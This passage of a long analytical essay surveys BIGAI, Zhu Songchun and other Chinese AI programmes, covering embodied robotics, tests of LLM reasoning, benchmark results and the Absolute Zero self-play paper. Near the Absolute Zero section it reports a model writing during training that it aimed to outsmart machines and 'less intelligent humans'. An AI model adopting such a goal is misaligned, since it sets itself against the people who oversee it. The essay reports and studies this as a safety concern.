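The cup is 2 metres to the robot's right and 3 metres behind it. A system that used only the current image would have to search the flat for it. BIGAI lists Embodied VideoAgent among its research, a method for building a lasting memory of where objects are from a robot's own camera and sensors.

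Execution is difficult for a different reason. Robots usually practise movements in simulation, where a motor may deliver more force than a real one can. A motor's maximum torque (turning force) falls as it speeds up, roughly as

τ_max = τ_0 · (1 − ω/ω_0)

τ_0 is the torque at standstill, ω is the speed and ω_0 is the speed at which torque falls to zero. With invented values of 100 newton-metres for τ_0 and 20 radians per second for ω_0, the motor can supply only 25 newton-metres at 15 radians per second. A backflip that needs 40 newton-metres at that speed will work in a simulation that ignores this limit but fail on a real robot.

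Researchers trained OmniXtreme, the motion controller that BIGAI released for Tong Brain in March 2026, in two stages, according to Beijing Daily's *Capable of Thomas Flares and Dozens of 'Dynamic Movements'* (2026). They first trained separate "expert" policies for different movements, then added reinforcement learning that accounts for the physical limits of real motors. The resulting single controller performs dozens of movements, including backflips and martial arts kicks, with a reported success rate above 90 per cent.

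This supports the idea that a robot can learn something from having a body that simulations leave out. But the engineers also built part of that knowledge into the training, whereas an advocate of embodiment would want the robot to discover it.

At the World Robot Conference in August 2026, BIGAI demonstrated Tong Xiaoyu (通小宇), a robot that runs the same software architecture that controls Tongtong in simulation. It presented slides by itself, let the audience interrupt with questions, answered them and resumed where it had stopped. To do this, the robot has to remember the unfinished talk, rank the question above the next slide and later reverse that ranking. BIGAI's developers say the system is more than a speech model, a vision model and a motor controller joined together.

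The demonstration does not establish that, because a chatbot with a record of the current slide could do much the same through a loudspeaker. It required little physical skill, while OmniXtreme's backflips require a great deal but no understanding of a situation. A better test of the whole loop would be a household errand in a flat the robot had never seen, with no operator and a published success rate. Tongtong's eight household tasks could be that test if BIGAI moved them out of the simulator.

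### Language models inside the robots

Much of the industry now puts language models in charge of robots, which ought to work badly if language without experience is empty. Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer describe LLMs as the usual "linguistic and reasoning backbone" of embodied systems, to which developers add vision and action. UBTech has run factory robots on a model based on DeepSeek's R1, and buyers of a humanoid from the Shenzhen company Digit can choose which firm's LLM it uses.

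Chang and colleagues trace the most influential design, the vision-language-action model, to Google DeepMind's RT-2. Its developers start with a model trained on images and text from the web and train it further on recordings of robots at work. They turn movements into something the model can write. If a hand can move up to 10 centimetres left or right, for example, they can divide that range into 256 steps, so that 3 centimetres to the right becomes

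(3 + 10) / 20 × 256 ≈ 166

The model looks at a picture, reads an instruction and predicts "166" in the same way as it would predict a word.

Google DeepMind reported in 2023 that RT-2 picked a rock to use as an improvised hammer. This is close to the test that Zhu's student had set with a table leg, and RT-2's knowledge of what a rock is good for came largely from the web, through a model with no body. RT-2 could apply skills such as grasping and lifting to new objects, but it learned the movements themselves from robot recordings, not from the web.

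Chinese surveys describe a similar division. *Embodied AI from LLMs to World Models* (2025), which Tsinghua researchers helped to write, calls LLMs extremely useful to robots that must carry out long instructions in ordinary language, but only one part of an embodied system. LLMs can choose only from a fixed list of actions described in words. According to the survey, multimodal models that go directly from images to movements are more promising, as are world models, which predict how a scene will change. Both still learn from large datasets.

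Investors seem to agree. A trade newspaper's special issue for the 2026 World Robot Conference reported that Chinese embodied AI companies raised 43.8 billion yuan in the first half of the year. More than half went to firms working on robot "brains", which the newspaper expects to centre on large models, and 12.8 per cent went to firms focused on robot bodies.

Embodied AI may also come to depend on scaling. Zhang Jianzhong, head of the chip company Moore Threads, argued at the conference that many Chinese robot models are far smaller than early LLMs and trained on a few dozen graphics cards or fewer. He expects the field's "ChatGPT moment" to need clusters of thousands or tens of thousands of cards (杨 and 贺, 2026). His company sells these cards, so he has a financial interest in the forecast. But if he is right, embodied AI will need big data and big computing power as well as robots.

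The weak claim has good support, at least for physical skill, since nobody has found a way to learn dexterity from text. The strong claim, that understanding in general requires experience with a body, needs different evidence. Researchers could train two models of the same size on the same text and images, give one of them a large amount of robot experience as well, and compare them on tasks with no physical side, such as proving a theorem or interpreting a contract. If the strong claim is true, the model with robot experience should do clearly better. Hannas and colleagues rely on statements, plans and paper counts, and include no such comparison.

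## How the criticisms of large models have held up

The programmes described so far all depend partly on claims about what LLMs cannot do, so the case for another route to general AI weakens if LLMs can do those things. BIGAI's researchers stated these claims in their most testable form in two 2023 papers, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was the strongest model. Others have since run newer models on many similar tests.

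### What BIGAI expected LLMs to lack

*Brain in a Vat* (Ma, Zhang and Zhu, 2023) takes its title from a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who imagined a brain in a tank of nutrients, with a computer feeding it a convincing illusion of ordinary life. The brain could talk fluently about cups, but Putnam argued that its word "cup" would not refer to real cups, because nothing connected the two. Ma and colleagues think an LLM is in the same position, because it relates symbols only to other symbols and not to the things they stand for.

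In their own demonstration, they opened two GPT-4 sessions, started with the remark "It is hot today", and let the sessions reply to each other. The sessions soon began thanking each other and were still doing so after five rounds. The researchers attribute this to the lack of grounding. But this was a single conversation, and OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to be a polite assistant. Two polite people with nothing to discuss might also end up thanking each other.

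Putnam's own work also provides an objection to comparing LLMs with his imagined brain. The brain had no link to the outside world, whereas LLMs learn from text written by people who had handled cups. Putnam said he could not tell an elm from a beech, but he held that his word "elm" referred to elms because other speakers could tell them apart. An LLM's words might get their meanings from other speakers in the same way. Ma and colleagues could reply that Putnam, unlike an LLM, could go and look at a tree.

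Most of their evidence comes from other groups' experiments, and it covers six limits:

| Predicted limit | Evidence in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | GPT-4 scored 28% on mathematics questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, where guessing gives 10% |
| Causal reasoning | GPT-4 scored 29 out of 100 on inferring causes from correlations, where guessing gives 20 |
| Learning from a few examples | GPT-4 solved 12% of the grid puzzles in a collection called ARC, which show a few solved examples each |
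| Social understanding | ChatGPT misjudged where a person would look for a ring |
| Grounding | Two GPT-4 sessions fell into a loop of thanks |
| Setting one's own goals | An argument, with no experiment |

### Swapping words for symbols

The second paper asks whether LLMs reason at all or only recall how words usually go together. Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are In-Context Semantic Reasoners rather than Symbolic Reasoners*, with Zhu among them, built ten invented family trees of 26 people each. They gave the models some facts and rules, such as

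sister(x, y) and mother(y, z) → aunt(x, z)

If Lisa is Alice's sister and Alice is Bob's mother, Lisa is Bob's aunt. A model that has read a lot about families can answer without using the rule. The researchers then replaced the names of the relations with codes:

r1(x, y) and r2(y, z) → r3(x, z)

Now the answer can come only from the rule. Formal logic depends on the form of a rule, not on what its words mean, so a system that reasons symbolically should do equally well on both versions. Any gap in performance shows how much the system relies on prior knowledge about families.

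GPT-4 showed a large gap. In the table, deduction means judging whether a statement follows from the rules, induction means writing out the rule behind a set of facts, and abduction means picking the facts and rule that explain an observation. The figures are percentages.

| Task | Real words | Codes | Guessing | Logic program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 91.1 | 67.6 | 50.1 | 100 |
| Induction | 53.9 | 8.9 | 3.6 | 57.1 |
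| Abduction | 69.2 | 44.2 | – | 100 |

Tang and colleagues also deleted the rules from the version with real words. GPT-4 scored 90.4 per cent without the rules and 90.0 per cent with them, so it had apparently been answering from general knowledge even when the rules were given.

Still, 67.6 per cent is well above chance. Ma and colleagues describe the scores with codes as close to random. That fits ChatGPT, which scored 53 to 56 per cent on deduction, but not GPT-4, which scored 68 to 71 per cent. Experiments with Peter Wason's card puzzle have shown that people also reason better about familiar subjects than about arbitrary letters, so a gap between the two does not prove that a system cannot reason.

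Researchers in Warsaw have since run a harder version on newer models. Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, gave each model the rules of a game in a logical language and a list of five moves, and asked for the resulting position. An answer counted only if every detail matched a simulator's. They then changed the names in the rules in three ways. These are the percentages of exact answers over 35 games:

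| Model | Real names | "term1", "term2" | Unrelated nouns | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.4 | 58.3 | 52.3 | 64.3 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38.9 | 8.3 | 1.4 | 7.9 |

Świechowski and colleagues call the loss of accuracy mild. That is fair for Gemini, which still got almost two-thirds of positions exactly right when the names were gibberish, but GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, lost four-fifths of its correct answers. Using nouns such as "chair" and "forest" as names reduced accuracy the most on average, probably because their ordinary meanings interfered.

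Meaning also interferes in other ways. The author of one farming game forgot to write that players keep their other goods when they acquire something new, so under the rules as written they lose those goods. The Gemini models let the players keep them. A person might do the same, but the task was to follow the rules. *Semantic Deception* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, fail at simple sums when misleading words replace the digits and operators.

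The test is also becoming less reliable, because meaningless symbols no longer guarantee that a problem is new to the model. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026), researchers gave the reasoning model QwQ-32B a disguised block-stacking puzzle, and its accuracy ranged from 5 to 47 per cent depending on the names they chose. When they used random strings, the model recognised the puzzle, presumably because its training data had included a version of it.

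Tang and colleagues were right about the models of 2023, and names still affected the performance of the models of 2025. But "rather than symbolic reasoners" is now too strong, since Gemini worked out two-thirds of those positions from random strings, which have no meanings it could have relied on.

### Mathematics and puzzles

Mathematics is where the prediction has aged worst. Ma and colleagues examined GPT-4's attempt at a problem from the 2022 International Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for every function f such that each positive x has exactly one positive y with

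x · f(y) + y · f(x) ≤ 2

The answer is f(x) = 1/x, which works because x/y + y/x is at least 2 and equals 2 only when x = y. GPT-4 gave the right function, but its proof relied on unproven assumptions and drew a conclusion that did not follow.

Three years later, OpenAI stated in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved long-standing open problems, including the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture is that in any network without a bridge (a link whose removal would cut the network in two), some collection of loops uses every link exactly twice. OpenAI is describing its own product, but it has published the proof, so mathematicians can check each step, as Ma and colleagues did with GPT-4's. Zhu's statement that LLMs lack mathematical reasoning, which Hannas and colleagues quoted in January 2025, is no longer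 tenable.

Large models have also improved on abstract puzzles. GPT-4 had solved 12 per cent of the first version of ARC. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 per cent on that version and 90.4 per cent on the second, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Each puzzle shows only a few examples of a hidden rule, so these scores are also evidence against the claim that LLMs cannot learn from little data, at least for this type of puzzle.

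### Causes and confidence

In 2023 the main evidence on causal reasoning was Corr2Cause, a benchmark in which models are told, in mostly symbolic terms, which variables are correlated and must work out what causes what. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) reports that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 did better on it than conventional ones. The paper also notes that conventional models could be trained to do well on the benchmark, but failed when the variables were relabelled.

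A newer test, *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026), is closer to a scientist's work. Each fictional case has a hidden causal structure, a story and a table of imperfect data, which the model can analyse by writing and running code. A program generates the cases, so researchers can produce new ones that are not in any model's training data.

In one of their cases, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation washes away soil. Permeable ground makes irrigation more likely and also reduces erosion, but nobody has measured how permeable the ground is. Some invented numbers show the trap. Suppose that permeable fields lose 2 tonnes of soil a year without irrigation and 4 with it, and that impermeable fields lose 6 without it and 8 with it. Irrigation adds 2 tonnes everywhere. If farmers irrigate only permeable fields, and half of the unirrigated fields are permeable, the averages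 are

irrigated: 4

not irrigated: (2 + 6) / 2 = 4

Irrigation looks harmless. Without further assumptions, no analysis of the table can recover the average effect over all the fields, so it may be right not to answer.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, correctly answered 96.1 per cent of the tasks with definite answers in the realistic exam and 90.4 per cent in the hard one. For some of these tasks, the correct response is to abstain. All twelve models could read the causal structure from the story almost perfectly. Replacing the story and its variable names also left the results stable, but the new names were meaningful too, so this does not repeat Tang's test.

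The remaining weakness is judging what the evidence allows. The most common reasoning error was claiming that an effect could be calculated when it could not. Some models that answered nearly every answerable question correctly still abstained on only about half of the unanswerable ones. The models also gave ranges meant to contain the true value 95 per cent of the time, but every model's ranges contained it less often. Three-quarters of the misses were ranges centred on the right value but too narrow.

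This supports a criticism from outside BIGAI. Hannas and colleagues report that Zheng Qinghua, president of Tongji University in Shanghai, complained that LLMs do not know when or why they are wrong. His complaint has held up better than Zhu's broader claim that LLMs lack causal reasoning.

### A game without instructions

Ma and colleagues considered learning by trial and error more important than any exam. They cited an experiment with a "blicket" machine, which lights up when objects called blickets are placed on it. Children work out which objects are blickets by trying different combinations. In a computer version from Zhu's group, LLMs did worse than a simple search. The researchers concluded that LLMs rely on what they have read and cannot turn new experience into knowledge.

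ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests much the same ability. It consists of 135 small games with no instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. Each game was solvable for people who had never seen it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the score for each level, which cannot exceed 1:

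score = (human's actions / AI's actions)²

The human figure is the second-best result among ten first-time players. An AI that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 scores 1 per cent. One that finishes every level with 26 per cent more actions than the person scores about 63 per cent.

The scores rose quickly, and they depended heavily on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and manages what the model remembers between moves:

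| 2026 | Model | Harness | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Official | 0.37 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.8 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official | 30.2 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own | 38.3 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Official | 62.7 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | With OpenAI's memory features | 99.9 |

The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action and cut off old material. In July, OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the old material instead, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The Astra run that scored 62.7 per cent cost $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and used a harness that lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The higher Astra figure comes from EconoTimes (2026), which reports both results.

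It matters whether a harness contains knowledge of the games. With a hand-written harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a known game and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one at the launch. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, rules out such help but accepts general settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for the test. By his standard, OpenAI's memory settings are legitimate. Even the lower Astra score is strong evidence against the claim that LLMs can't learn from their own experiments.

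The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 5 made much smaller gains on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. In a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way, it scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games similar to those in ARC-AGI-3, which developers could have done once its format was public. His test cannot show what data Anthropic used, but it suggests that some of the model's ability is narrower than its headline scores imply.

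### More than a bigger model

None of this proves that enlarging models is enough. The clearest evidence that other changes can raise scores is GPT-5.6 Sol, which got its extra points on ARC-AGI-3 from two settings, with no added parameters. OpenAI says the score tripled, which implies a starting score nearer 13 per cent than the official 7.8. The causal tests let models run code, and reasoning models owe much to reinforcement learning, which rewards working that leads to good answers. But developers have also kept using more computing power, and good reasoning models start from large ones, so the results do not isolate what size contributed.

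Zhu's statement about scaling holds up if taken literally, because he said only that adding parameters to existing models would not produce general AI. His stronger claim, that faults such as weak mathematics are inherent to LLMs, has not held up. In 2023 Ma and colleagues identified one thing LLMs lacked when they wrote that reasoning needs slow, deliberate thought as well as quick association. Developers later supplied much of this by training LLMs to reason at length, without the new cognitive architecture that Ma's paper called for.

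The harness also partly supports the critics. Zhu objects that LLMs have no cognitive architecture, and a store of notes that persists between moves is a small part of one. Hannas and colleagues had already pointed out that external programs could correct weaknesses such as basic arithmetic, and that a set of specialised systems would be more like a brain. But the added parts are simple and are built around an ordinary LLM, so they look more like an extension of the mainstream route than a replacement for it.

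### Bodies, people and motives

The criticisms about the physical world are still the best supported, since the leading models of 2025 almost always failed the spatial tasks, such as jigsaws, in BIGAI's household test. But ARC-AGI-3 scores have risen rapidly, which is a reason not to read too much into failures of that kind.

Better scores on tasks such as jigsaws would settle the practical part of the grounding claim, but not the philosophical part, which is whether an LLM's word "cup" refers to cups.

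Social understanding is harder to judge from the evidence so far. In one question put to ChatGPT, Natalie puts a ring in box A, and Michal moves it to box B while Natalie is still in the room. ChatGPT answered that Natalie would look in box A because she had not seen the move, which is the right answer to a more familiar story in which she leaves. Hannas and colleagues report that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5's weak results on tests of this type. But a correct answer now would prove little, since the question has been public since 2023. A convincing test would need new stories with small changes to who saw what, and preferably live interaction with people. BIGAI's household scores for social tasks don't separate understanding people from moving objects.

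Of the six limits, the inability to set one's own goals has been tested least. Players of ARC-AGI-3 have to discover the goal, but the game's designers chose it. The Tong Test comes closer to testing this limit with scenes that have no set task, but BIGAI has not explained how to use them to distinguish an LLM with a standing instruction from an agent with its own values.

### Performance and intelligence

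In July 2026, Zhu responded to the recent results by saying that people mistake performance for intelligence. The 2023 papers partly support this objection. GPT-4 scored as well on family relations when it was given no rules as when it was given them, so its high score was weak evidence that it followed rules. Ma and colleagues compared benchmark results to students' marks, which do not measure how well a student can learn, and warned that LLMs may have seen the test questions in training.

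The opposite position is that sufficiently reliable performance counts as reasoning. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that if reasoning models come to match the results of deductive reasoning, the steps they write down plausibly express a real underlying reasoning process. This is persuasive only where the written steps are sound and the model's answer depends on them. GPT-4's Olympiad attempt shows that a model can give a correct answer with a broken proof.

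One reading of Zhu's reply is that LLMs do well only on problems similar to their training data and will fail on new ones. A clear test result could count against that prediction. Testers would need to write many kinds of game after a model's training had ended, keep them private, and have the model play each one under several sets of names, including misleading ones. If one LLM, with the same general settings throughout, learned all the games as quickly as first-time human players, memory would be a poor explanation. Astra's 99.9 per cent is some evidence of this kind, but Witness and the renaming experiments are reasons to wait for a broader test.

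Zhu may instead mean that a system without motives of its own is not intelligent however well it performs. No test score could count against that, because it is a definition. But then test scores couldn't show that BIGAI's own agent, Tongtong, is intelligent either, and the institute bases Tongtong's mental age on them. To make the claim testable, Zhu would have to name something that an agent without its own values can't do. The natural candidate is months of useful, unprompted work in a changing home. If an LLM with only a standing instruction did that as well as an agent with a separate value system, it would be hard to argue that general intelligence requires such a system.

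## How the programmes changed after ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Zhu Songchun has not changed his definition of intelligence since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, but some of his institute's researchers have since tested and trained large language models (LLMs). The institute's spin-off companies sell products to people who use LLMs. The Tsinghua and brain-inspired groups have also moved towards LLMs, though some of their leaders had never rejected them.

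### Zhu before and after DeepSeek

Zhu made his Everest comparison about China's LLM developers early in 2024, and he was no less critical a year later. In an interview published in *Song-Chun Zhu* (Yuan, 2025), he discussed the "Battle of the Hundred Models" of 2023, when Chinese companies rushed to release LLMs. He thought investors had pushed them all into the same field, where they made quick imitations and wasted society's resources. He also rejected the idea that general AI is simply big data, big computing power and large models, because it leaves out better algorithms.

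The interview appeared on 12 January 2025, and eight days later DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. R1 supports Zhu's point about algorithms, since much of its ability came from a training method that rewards right answers. The charge of imitation fits R1 less well. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a paper with two BIGAI co-authors, describes R1 as the first model with openly available parameters to match OpenAI's o1. But R1 is a very large language model, so its success is not evidence that general AI needs a different kind of system.

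Zhu's list of requirements for general AI got shorter. The 2024 Tong Test article listed five features. In January 2025 he gave Yuan three: an agent can complete unlimited tasks, finds tasks for itself, and makes decisions driven by its values. Understanding causes and having a body were no longer on the list. He may only have been simplifying for a newspaper, because BIGAI still describes Tongtong as driven by "value and causality". LLMs are hardest to test on the three features that remain. In July 2026 he was still objecting that people mistake performance for intelligence, so his core thesis has not changed.

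### LooGLE, a reading test for language models

A year after ChatGPT, BIGAI researchers published *LooGLE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that tests whether LLMs that accept long texts also understand them. Earlier tests mostly asked for a fact stated in one sentence or paragraph, which a model can answer by finding the right passage, however long the text is.

The dataset contains 776 documents averaging about 19,000 words, including research papers, Wikipedia articles, and film and television scripts. All of them date from 2022 or later, to reduce the chance that a model had seen them in training. Students wrote 1,101 of the 6,448 questions by hand to require evidence from widely separated parts of a text, with a recommended distance of at least 5,000 words between the first and last piece. One student wrote each of these questions, and another, who did not know the writer's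 identity, answered it after reading the whole document. The two agreed about 82 per cent of the time, and the first student then revised the questions and answers.

All eight models that Li and colleagues tested did markedly worse on the questions with scattered evidence. Asking the models to reason step by step and making technical changes that let them accept longer texts each helped only a little. The researchers offered the test as a guide for building models with "true long-context understanding", a goal for people who want to improve LLMs.

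The successor is harder. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LooGLE v2*, from Peking University, BIGAI and the Beijing Institute of Technology, used court cases, company reports, records of computer games and software code. The texts average 256,000 tokens, and some run to two million. In one task, the model has to read two versions of a program and name the files that changed. The score compares the set P of files that it names with the true set T:

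score = |P ∩ T| / |P ∪ T|

If the model names files a, b and c, and the files that changed are b, c, d and e, two of the five files appear in both sets, so the score is 0.4.

The best of the ten models scored 59.2 per cent overall. He and colleagues conclude that LLMs can understand only much shorter texts than their makers claim. But the models failed partly because the researchers cut the middle out of any text that was too long for a model. A model limited to 128,000 tokens would have received only half of an average text. The ten models include GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 but none from 2026, so the score is also weak evidence about current systems.

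### Absolute Zero: a model that sets its own exercises

*Absolute Zero* brings BIGAI's ideas much closer to LLM training. It starts from DeepSeek's "zero" setting, in which developers take a model that has only learned to predict text and train it directly with rewards for correct answers, without showing it worked solutions. People still have to collect thousands of questions with known answers, so Zhao and colleagues wanted the model to write the questions too.

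The questions are about short computer programs. Each has three parts, a program p, an input i and an output o, where

o = p(i)

Training repeats a cycle of proposing, solving and checking.

In the proposing step, the model receives a few of its earlier questions and a request for something different. It might write a program that adds up the even numbers in a list and suggest the input [1, 2, 3, 4]. Python then runs the program, which has to finish without errors, use no software packages from a list of risky ones and give the same result twice. Here the result is 6, which completes the question without any person having to know the answer.

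In the solving step, the same model has to work out a missing part. There are three kinds of question:

- Deduction: given the program and the input [1, 2, 3, 4], the model has to predict the output, 6.
- Abduction: given the program and the output 6, it has to find an input that produces it. [6] is as good as the original list.
- Induction: given some inputs with their outputs and a short description, it has to write the program. Python tests its program on further pairs that the model has not seen.

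In 2023, Tang and colleagues, including a BIGAI researcher who also worked on *Absolute Zero*, found GPT-4 weak at these three kinds of reasoning. Tasks that require them began as a test of LLMs' limits and are now also used to train LLMs.

In the checking step, Python decides whether each answer is right. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong one costs 0.5, and one in the wrong format costs 1. The model also earns a reward for the question itself, which depends on the share s of several attempts that succeed:

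r_propose = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1, otherwise 1 − s

A question that the model solves in two attempts out of eight earns 0.75. One that it always or never solves earns nothing, because there is nothing to learn from it yet. The hardest questions that the model ever solves earn the most, since one success in eight earns 0.875 and four in eight earn only 0.5. Zhao and colleagues, however, say that the formula favours moderate difficulty.

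The rewards then change the model's parameters. A reward of 0.5 may be good for one kind of question and poor for another, so the method compares each reward r with the average μ for the same kind of question and the same role, proposing or solving:

A = (r − μ) / σ

Here σ is the typical spread of those rewards. Suppose μ, the average reward, is 0.3 and σ is 0.2. A reward of 0.5 then gives A = 1, and training makes that response more likely. If μ were 0.7, A would be −1 and training would make the response less likely.

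The researchers gave the model one example to start with, a program that returns its input unchanged, and found that even this was unnecessary. They then tested the trained models on programming and mathematics problems written by people. The scores are the average of the two subjects, in per cent:

| Starting model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion parameters | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
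| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |

Most of the gain was in mathematics, although the model had practised only on programs. The 14-billion-parameter model's mathematics score rose from 20.2 to 43.0 per cent. This is good evidence that practice on self-made questions in one subject can improve reasoning in another.

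The lead over models that learned from human questions is smaller than the paper's headline suggests. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 50.4 overall, against 48.6 for the best of those models, which was trained on 57,000 questions. The model trained on human questions was better at mathematics (41.6 against 39.1). It also started from the ordinary version of Qwen, whereas the 7-billion-parameter model started from a version specialised in code. When Zhao and colleagues used the ordinary version, their method scored 46.8, below the 48.6 reached with human questions. On Llama, their method scored 19.2, against 20.5 for a method using human questions.

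"Zero data" applies only to the last stage of training, much like SpikingBrain's "2 per cent", because Alibaba had already trained the starting model, Qwen2.5. "Small data, big task" therefore works here as an addition to a large model. The gains grew with the size of the starting model, and Zhao and colleagues conclude from this that further scaling would help.

*Absolute Zero* includes an agent that generates its own tasks, which BIGAI considers essential to general intelligence. But the model's tasks all concern short programs, and its designers fixed in advance what makes a task worth doing. It has no values about tidiness or other people. The preference for useful questions also contributed little to its score. When the researchers trained the model only to solve questions, not to write them, the score fell by just 1.4 points, to 45.4. Removing the induction questions instead lowered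 it by 3.0 points.

The method may also have unwelcome effects. During training, the Llama version wrote that its aim was "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers call this an "uh-oh moment" and ask for work on safer training. One passage does not show that the model had such a goal, but people have less control over a curriculum they did not write.

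*Absolute Zero* shows that some of BIGAI's staff now pursue the institute's aims with the method that Zhu considers a dead end. It does not amount to a new programme for the institute, because only two of its eleven authors work there. Most of the others are at Tsinghua, and Zhu is not an author.

### BIGAI's agents and companies

BIGAI still describes its approach as the opposite of models that depend on massive data and computing power. In the same brochure for the World Robot Conference, it presents Tongtong as a "professional" and reports agents at work in more than 20 industries. Besides those in the hospital and the schools, one provides a learning service to more than 1.48 million users at China Telecom. Another listens for leaks of molten metal at six aluminium companies, and BIGAI claims it is over 90 per cent accurate. A third handles warnings for China Tower, which runs the country's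 mobile phone masts, and BIGAI says it has improved their handling by 50 per cent. BIGAI does not explain how it measured any of these results.

BIGAI's brochure does not name the models the agents run on. If they use Tongtong's own architecture, they are evidence that it works outside a simulator, but if they are ordinary LLMs with added software, they support the mainstream approach. One of the jobs, answering workers' technical questions at an energy company in Fujian, is a standard use for an LLM. Detecting leaks by sound probably needs only a small specialised network.

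The spin-off companies provide more clues:

| Company | Business | Funding that BIGAI reports |
|---|---|---|
| DMAI (暗物智能) | Builds and runs AI computing centres, trains models, runs industry agents | Over 1 billion yuan raised |
| 德塔智能 | "Brains" for humanoid robots, using Tong Brain | Over 100 million yuan raised, valued at 1.5 billion |
| 通智芯片 | Planned chip for general AI | Nearly 100 million yuan raised |
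| Imago (通像) | Expressive faces for robots | Seeking 30 million yuan |

The robot company uses a model called LEO-VL, which BIGAI says leads on 3D benchmarks. Another venture, 通境, supports one-person businesses and is based on the city of Chongqing's "spatio-temporal" large model.

DMAI's new business is the furthest from the original theory. The company issued the English version of Zhu's 2017 essay, and its Chinese name refers to the "dark matter" that pixels leave out. It now offers computing power and "domestic chips, domestic models", although BIGAI adds that it can do complex tasks with little data. The planned chip is to include special circuits for causal inference and physical simulation, which Zhu's agents would need. BIGAI also advertises that the chip will suit very large models, run transformers and work with the software developers commonly use for LLMs.

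The businesses have changed more than Zhu's theory has. Selling to LLM users does not make the theory wrong, and a company whose chip could run only Tongtong would have few customers. The two businesses that stay closest to the theory are Imago, which says it will base its model of facial expression on the U–V theory, and the robot company, with its Tong Brain software.

### Tsinghua after ChatGPT

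Zhang Bo, the founder of third-generation AI, gave his most open account of how LLMs had changed his mind at a conference that Tsinghua held with Zhipu in Beijing on 10 January 2026. According to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), an abridged translation, he used to strongly oppose his students starting companies, but since LLMs appeared he has thought that the best students should do so. He wants entrepreneurs to make AI as widely available as water or electricity.

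He now also credits machines with more ability. In 2020 his group concluded that deep learning had reached sensation but not perception. In 2026 he said that AI systems had already become "functional or action-oriented subjects", the first of three levels he described. Machines at the second level, which can bear responsibility, do not exist yet, and he thought they would be very hard to build.

Zhang did not say in that talk whether LLMs belong to the third generation. By his group's definition, the answer depends on what counts as knowledge. LLMs use data, algorithms and computing power, and they absorb a great deal of human knowledge from text. If that is enough, they already combine all four elements. But the 2020 paper included knowledge partly so that people could follow a system's reasoning, and nobody can read an LLM's knowledge from its parameters. By that stricter standard, LLMs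 are at most a step towards the third generation. The caption to a 2024 interview with Zhang on the broadcaster CGTN, scripted by Du Junzhi, still lists knowledge separately from data, which suggests he had not dropped the distinction.

His colleagues' work has changed more. RealAI, the company that grew out of the group, now tests and protects large models. Zhu Jun, who directed the centre for third-generation AI, co-founded Shengshu Technology in 2023. Its Vidu model generates video from text, which continues his research on probabilistic models but does not involve reasoning with written rules. The programme still aims for trustworthy AI, but its best-known products no longer depend on joining symbols to vectors.

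Tang Jie, at the same university, had changed direction more sharply before ChatGPT existed. His laboratory was strong in knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things, such as "Beijing is the capital of China". Tang told the 2026 conference that in 2019, the year Zhang's centre opened, the laboratory stopped that work and moved everyone to large models. He described the halt as temporary.

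Tang then listed what people have and LLMs lack: the ability to combine sight, sound and touch; lasting memory with continual learning; and self-awareness. Much of this list could have come from critics of scaling, but Tang treats these as features to add to large models, which he also plans to keep scaling. The critics think a machine needs a body to become intelligent, whereas Tang expects AI to enter the physical world only after it can combine the senses and complete long tasks on phones and computers.

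Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, told the conference that Chinese researchers prefer safe problems, such as training a large model, which others have already shown to be possible. He said that fewer work on long-term memory or continual learning, where nobody knows whether a solution exists. According to ChinaTalk, he thought that China might still have too few people willing to break with established approaches.

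### From spiking networks to language models

DeepSeek put brain researchers under pressure to justify their work. Liberation Daily (2025) opened an interview with the neuroscientist Pu Muming by asking whether scientists still need to study the brain, now that LLMs seem more powerful in many respects. Pu praised DeepSeek highly and expected 2025 to be one of the most memorable years for Chinese science in recent decades. The newspaper put his answer under the heading "Going from 1 to 100". In Chinese discussions of science, "from 0 to 1" means an original breakthrough, and "from 1 to 100" means developing an existing idea. Zhu had called for breakthroughs "from zero to one" a few weeks earlier.

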